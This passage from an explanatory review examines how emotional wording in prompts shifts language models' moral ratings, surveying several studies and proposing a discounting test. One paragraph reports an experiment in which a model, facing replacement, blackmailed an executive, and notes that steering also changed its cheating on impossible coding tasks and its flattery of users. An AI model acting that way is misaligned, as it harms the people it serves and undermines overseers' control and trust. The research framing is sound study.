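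Defendants' statements softened Gemini-3-Flash's judgments more than any other model's, by an average of 0.55 points, even though it had barely distinguished pleasant from unpleasant emotions in Saim and Jiang's experiment. A model that resists a single emotion word can evidently still be swayed by a longer appeal. But these statements added claims about what happened as well as emotion. One defendant, accused of stabbing her partner, says that he had threatened her for weeks and came at her with a bottle. A juror who believes her has a new reason for leniency, while one who doubts her may think she is admitting to the stabbing. Wu's comparison can't separate the effect of her distress from that of her story.

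*Judge AI* (2026) also found that sympathy had limited influence, at least on an older model. GPT-4o decided a legal case by following precedent, much as law students had, while experienced judges were more influenced by whether the defendant was sympathetic.

### Picnics and foul smells

None of these studies of narrators and defendants used the kind of incidental feeling that Schwarz and Clore studied. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) came closer by putting unrelated passages before moral questions. The passages were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, with topics such as a picnic, getting ready for work and a foul smell, respectively. The study tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters.

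In one test, the models chose between two actions, one of which was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the right action by about 30 percentage points compared with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, however, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model. Most of the 30-point drop must therefore have come from putting any irrelevant passage before the question. Without the neutral passages, Shaw and colleagues could easily have mistaken the effect of distraction for an effect of emotion. Saim and Jiang's experiment has no equivalent control.

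When the models judged other people's everyday behavior, unpleasant passages made Gemma-3-4B more likely to call the behavior wrong, by 48 points compared with no passage and 53 points compared with neutral passages. The effects were smaller on GPT-4.1 than on the other models. The passages also changed verdicts on longer stories from the Reddit forum, but in no consistent direction.

Shaw and colleagues then told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context, much like the reminder about the weather in Schwarz and Clore's telephone study. The instruction did not reliably help. The effect grew in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, whereas discounting would have reduced it.

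### Asking the model how it feels

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured the judge's emotion instead of a narrator's. People and models watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could then give up some of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. After seeing the division, they also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how intense the feeling was. The models were GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two from DeepSeek, all now old.

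People punished more when the split was more unequal, and less when punishing cost more. The models already punished at a high rate when the split was 16 to 14, and cost generally affected their decisions less. Ratings of unpleasantness also predicted punishment much more closely in most of the models than in people. With cost held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people.

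To test whether emotion caused the punishment, Liu and colleagues left out the emotion question in some runs. Asking about emotion increased punishment, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. People also punished more when asked about emotion than when asked to solve a math problem on the same kind of grid. Liu and colleagues call these results the first causal evidence that emotion guides models' moral decisions.

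The experiment shows that asking a model how it feels about an unfair division increases punishment. This is a weaker conclusion than that an emotion causes the punishment. The question draws attention to the unfairness, and a model that has just written an extremely negative number still has that number in its context when it decides, which makes punishing the more natural continuation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model's emotional language may correspond to an internal state. To show that such a state drives punishment, researchers would have to change the state while keeping the question and the division of points the same.

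## Why the predictions fail for machine judgments

Affect-as-information theory is about a judge's own feelings, but Saim and Jiang varied the narrator's. When a model gives a low rating to "Feeling anger, I disowned my foster parents," the anger is the narrator's. The original theory would apply to the model only if reading that sentence put the model in a state that works like a feeling, that state changed the rating, and the change disappeared once the model had reason to attribute the state to something unrelated. Saim and Jiang did not test any of these conditions.

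The theory's extension to other people's emotions doesn't require the judge to feel anything, but a judge who treats the man's anger as evidence does have to work out what he is angry about. Saim and Jiang's prediction leaves out that step and relies on valence, so a model that counts remorse in the man's favor is an exception to it. Some of the failed predictions therefore count only against the valence version of the theory.

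### An angry narrator is not an angry onlooker

Saim and Jiang explain the low ratings after anger and disgust with the CAD triad hypothesis, which they take to predict that these emotions signal a moral transgression. But the hypothesis makes that prediction about onlookers' emotions. The man's own anger suggests that his foster parents did wrong, so for anger the hypothesis points to the opposite result. Disgust is less clear, because a narrator can be disgusted with himself.

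The hypothesis also pairs each emotion with a kind of wrong, and a single acceptability rating can't show which kind a model inferred. A proper test would attribute the emotion to a third party ("My sister was disgusted that I disowned my foster parents"), then ask separately whether the act was unfair and whether it was degrading, much as Heerdink's team asked people.

### Valence fades in larger models, but remorse may not

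Saim and Jiang report each model's average shifts with and without remorse and relief. If all six emotions in each group were equally common, those averages imply a shift for remorse and relief alone, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-5.1. The table gives the results for the contested situations. Its first column of figures is the average shift for the other five pleasant emotions minus the average shift for the other five unpleasant ones.

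| Model | Pleasant minus unpleasant | Remorse | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.70 | +0.40 | +1.06 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 1.39 | +2.80 | −1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22 | +1.78 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | +0.70 | −0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.94 | +0.92 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.70 | +0.91 | −0.43 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.38 | +0.83 | −0.77 |

The figures in the last two columns are rough. For example, Qwen-3-30B's figure would be +1.74 if GPT-5.1 had picked remorse for a quarter of the situations. Still, in both the Qwen and Llama families, valence has roughly half as much effect on the larger model as on the smaller one. The effect of remorse grows with model size in one family and shrinks in the other, so it isn't safe to generalize that larger models shift less in response to remorse.

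### Associations between words

Perhaps the models learned that "joy" often appears near praise and "disgust" near condemnation. A model could then rate any sentence containing "joy" more highly without working out who felt what about whom. Saim and Jiang favor a similar explanation, since people write about right and wrong with feeling and models learn from what people write.

Word associations explain the valence effect well. They also explain why anger lowers ratings even of reasonable claims, where a person would see that the narrator has reason to be angry. They would explain the narrowing gap too, if larger models depend less on single words and more on the whole sentence.

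Remorse is harder to explain this way, because people mostly write about it in connection with crimes and betrayals. Saim and Jiang answer that models have learned to associate it with forgiveness. That may be true, but researchers can explain any result this way if they choose the association after seeing the result. To test the explanation, someone would have to measure the associations in a large body of text first and then predict the shifts. Relief is also a problem, since it usually accompanies good news but seems to lower ratings in five of the seven models.

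Some evidence from inside models suggests that a sentence's tone could affect moral judgments. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept. They can then "steer" the model by adding that direction to its activations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) did this in 14 models. Adding a direction for favorable evaluation raised the models' evaluations of moral content, and had much the same effect on content about other norms and on plain descriptions. These models apparently use a general signal for good and bad in both moral and other judgments. If the word "joy" strengthens that signal, it could raise a moral rating by accident, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

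Words alone can't explain the effect, however. Shaw and colleagues also showed three models pictures, such as beautiful scenery or garbage, before giving them a moral choice. Unpleasant pictures made the models less likely to choose the clearly right action, as unpleasant passages had, though the effect was weaker. A picture of garbage contains no emotion word, but it could still activate the same associations as the word "disgusting", so the result counts against only the simplest version of the explanation.

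### Inference about the narrator

A model might instead reason backward from the man's emotion to his motives and character, as the friend does at dinner. This reverse appraisal fits remorse best, because a narrator who is sorry seems to accept the norm he broke. It also explains why remorse helps someone who has done something questionable but does little for someone who says "I deserve a raise." All four human annotators rated acts as more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, so the models may have learned a connection that people make.

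Relief fits reasonably well too. Saim and Jiang suggest that it "presupposes prior wrongdoing", which is too strong, because relief presupposes only a threat. A parent who feels relieved after cutting off a daughter's internet access may just be glad that the arguments are over. But a model that inferred hidden wrongdoing in some cases would still give lower ratings on average. Saim and Jiang also propose that pride in a questionable act looks callous. They call this moral licensing, a term that normally refers to people feeling free to behave badly after doing something good, but the idea is plausible.

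Anger is the main difficulty for the predictions. It lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by about two points, although the same model showed the largest benefit from remorse. If the model were inferring why someone with a fair claim is angry, anger should have lowered these ratings very little. The apparent rise in Qwen-3-8B's ratings after relief is also easier to explain by the pleasantness of the word.

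*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) found that models have some of what such inferences require. The researchers used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. The writers had reported what they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. The researchers asked ten models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, to name the emotion. In all ten, information about the emotion formed around the middle layers, or processing steps. When the researchers copied the activations at those layers from one description to another, the model often named the first description's emotion.

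Tak's team then changed the appraisals inside the smallest Llama model. Strengthening its representation of someone else being responsible made "anger" a more common answer, and weakening it made "guilt" more common. Strengthening pleasantness made "joy" and "pride" more common. These results are close to what appraisal theory predicts for people, although the team acknowledges that the appraisals might be correlated with the emotions without producing them.

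The models went from an event to an emotion, whereas a moral judge has to work back from a stated emotion to how the narrator saw the event. The study also measured which emotion the models named and collected no moral ratings. It makes inference a more plausible explanation but doesn't show that inference happens when a model rates an act.

Models can also draw the wrong inference from context. Shaw and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a question after an unrelated passage about a messy roommate, then read the reasoning it produced before answering. The model wrote that the person might be "in a bad mood" because of the roommate, and considered how that would affect the decision. It was predicting what someone would do after a bad experience, but the question was what to do. Shaw and colleagues suspect that people often tell stories about bad experiences to excuse bad behavior, and that a model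 trained to produce likely text learns to continue them that way.

### An internal state that works like a feeling

The explanation closest to the original theory is that emotional text changes the model's internal state, which then affects its judgment as a mood affects a person's. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and averaged its activations for each emotion to get an "emotion vector". They then steered the model with these vectors and observed its behavior.

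In one test, the model played an office assistant that learned from company emails that a new system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone predicts the effect no better here than it does in people. Steering also changed how often the model cheated on impossible programming tasks and how readily it flattered users.

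Another of their experiments comes closer to affect-as-information. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers added an emotion vector only while it was processing the descriptions of some of them. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on the Elo scale, which on the usual version of that scale would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Adding "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points. The emotion vector added during a description thus affected how the model evaluated the activity, as an integral feeling affects judgment in the theory.

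But preferring an activity is different from judging it morally, and the experiment did not collect acceptability ratings. The 171 emotions included "angry", "disgusted", "remorseful" and "relieved", so the experiment would be easy to extend to moral judgments. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model experiences anything.

In their results, the model represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along nearly unrelated directions, which suggests that it doesn't just take on a narrator's emotion. When a user describes a dreadful day, the vectors active at the start of the reply may differ sharply from those active during the message, and the "loving" vector tends to rise whatever the user feels. So if an internal state explains why remorse raises ratings, it is more likely to resemble sympathy for the narrator than his remorse.

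This explanation does little to explain why valence matters less in larger models, because states of this kind exist at every size researchers have examined. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changes behavior in models with as few as 124 million parameters. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, found that steering also changes small models' choices in strategic games, though often unstably and not always as people would expect. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) shifted the emotional tone of models' text in several languages, but changing tone is very different from changing a moral judgment.

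*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which Norbert Schwarz coauthored, measured moral ratings among other outcomes. The researchers gave emotions to the judge instead of the narrator, mostly using Qwen-3-4B. They either told the model in the prompt to feel an emotion or steered its activations. With both methods, disgust made it condemn wrongs more harshly. Anger led it to recommend more severe punishment.

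The study therefore shows that a state inside a model can change its moral ratings. But it treats harsher judgments after disgust as the human pattern, and large experiments have found that effect to be tiny or absent in people. A model that becomes much harsher when disgusted may resemble the early psychology papers more than it resembles people.

### Compliance with the prompt

Saim and Jiang's rating prompt implied that the emotions should change the ratings, which could explain why most ratings moved at least a little. But it didn't indicate which way they should move, so complying also requires a guess at what the person asking expects. That guess could draw on common beliefs about emotion, such as the belief that remorse is to a wrongdoer's credit. Compliance could therefore make a shift larger, while word associations or inference determine its direction.

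Its prediction about larger models is ambiguous. They generally follow instructions better, but the prompt also included an instruction to rate each version independently, and following it would reduce the shifts.

In the 2026 study, Tak and colleagues show what compliance can look like. A model told to feel fear worked out that a gamble was the better bet, then reasoned that "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles." Models told to feel only mild fear never gambled. Steering the model's activations instead had smaller, less reliable effects, but the model still responded to how good the bet was. The researchers call the first pattern "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking". Saim and Jiang's prompt seems much more likely to produce the first.

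Compliance can't account for everything either, because Shaw and colleagues found a change without asking their models about one. The explanations probably combine. Word associations fit the smallest models best, and inference fits remorse and relief in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. The prompt may also have enlarged the shifts in all the models. Nobody examined the internal workings of the seven models as they rated the narrators, so it is unknown whether an internal state contributed.

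### The pill test

Schwarz and Clore's method suggests a way to separate these explanations, which is to give the narrator's emotion an unrelated cause. A model could rate the following sentences in separate conversations, with no mention of emotion in the instructions:

1. I disowned my foster parents.
2. I disowned my foster parents, and I feel angry as I write this.
3. I disowned my foster parents, and I feel angry as I write this because of a new pill I'm taking.
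4. I disowned my foster parents, and I'm taking a new pill as I write this.

The second rating minus the first gives the effect of unexplained anger (E₁). The third minus the fourth gives the effect of anger that the pill explains (E₂), and the fourth sentence controls for the mention of a pill. Suppose the ratings are 4.0, 3.0, 3.9 and 4.0. Then E₁ is −1.0 and E₂ is −0.1, as discounting predicts. If the third rating were 3.0, E₂ would also be −1.0, and the model would be responding to the word "angry" regardless of what caused the anger.

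The sentences place the man's anger in the present because a pill that made him angry when he cut off his foster parents might excuse him. A higher rating would then reflect the excuse as well as discounting. Testing remorse would need a stranger pill, perhaps one that makes people feel sorry about everything they have ever done. A model that infers character from remorse should then stop giving him credit for it, while a model that associates "sorry" with forgiveness should keep giving it.

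Nobody appears to have run this test on a language model. Shaw and colleagues came closest. They told models to ignore irrelevant context, which didn't reliably help, but their passages had nothing to do with the narrator's feelings. Tak and colleagues leave inducing emotions with a less obvious source to future work, since a prompt that tells a model what to feel makes the source explicit. A judge who uses feelings as evidence should discount an emotion they were told to feel. The models told to feel fear did the opposite, which suggests that they were playing a role.

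Even a positive result from the pill test would be about the narrator's emotion. To test the original theory, researchers would have to steer a model toward disgust, tell it in half the runs that something unrelated had caused the disgust, and see whether its extra harshness disappeared in those runs.

### When a shift is an error

One of Saim and Jiang's narrators buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting a shelter dog. She feels joy in one version and remorse in the other. The two versions should get almost the same rating if the ratings measure whether she acted wrongly, but the ratings may reasonably differ if they measure blame or character. "Acceptable" could refer to any of these, so a higher rating for the remorseful buyer isn't necessarily a mistake.

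Agreement with people is an imperfect standard for deciding which shifts in judgment are mistakes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Adding vivid details of suffering, such as "terrified screams", made nearly all the models more willing to break the moral rule. It also made 132 people more willing to do so, by about 10 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the models are wrong to respond to the screams must think the same of the people, unless the screams reveal that the hostages are in more danger than the original description implied.

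Models and people also responded to different dilemmas. For each dilemma, Sauter and Schirmer compared how much the vivid details shifted each model's judgments and people's judgments. Among the six models they list as each developer's best match, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. These figures are imprecise because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas, but a model could clearly match the human average while responding to different dilemmas than people did.

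The strongest reason to call the shifts a fault is that anyone can exploit them. People can type "feeling remorse" without feeling any, and a model that reads only one sentence can't check whether it is true. Tak and colleagues warn that people could choose emotional prompts to push a model toward harsher recommendations without changing the evidence. Someone appealing a website ban could instead ask for leniency "out of love".

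Exploitation also destroys whatever the emotion was worth as evidence. Suppose half of narrators are truly sorry, and that 80% of them say so, compared with 20% of those who aren't. The chance that a narrator who claims remorse is sincere is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Once people learn that remorse improves the rating, perhaps 70% of the insincere will claim it too. The chance then falls to

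(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 53%,

which is barely better than the 50% the model could have assumed without reading the word. A model that keeps giving the same credit for remorse is now making a mistake, even if its original response was reasonable.

A defender can reply that human judges face the same problem and don't solve it by ignoring emotion. They look for signs that the person has given something up out of remorse, and they ask questions. A model that disregarded every emotion would be hard to manipulate in this way, but it would miss that someone read a friend's diary out of compassion rather than spite. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small shifts reflect good judgment or insensitivity.

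The proposed remedies differ in how well they preserve that information. Shaw and colleagues suggest cutting a prompt down to the core facts of the case, which would remove the foul smells but might also remove a relevant motive. Sauter and Schirmer show that steering can make a model more or less sensitive to context, and suggest low sensitivity for legal work and higher sensitivity for a personal assistant. But a single sensitivity setting changes how much context counts without distinguishing a scream from a motive. Asking about wrongness, blame, character and punishment separately would be simpler. The man's remorse could then improve the model's view of his character without changing its judgment of what he did to his foster parents. If that judgment did change, the error would be easy to see.
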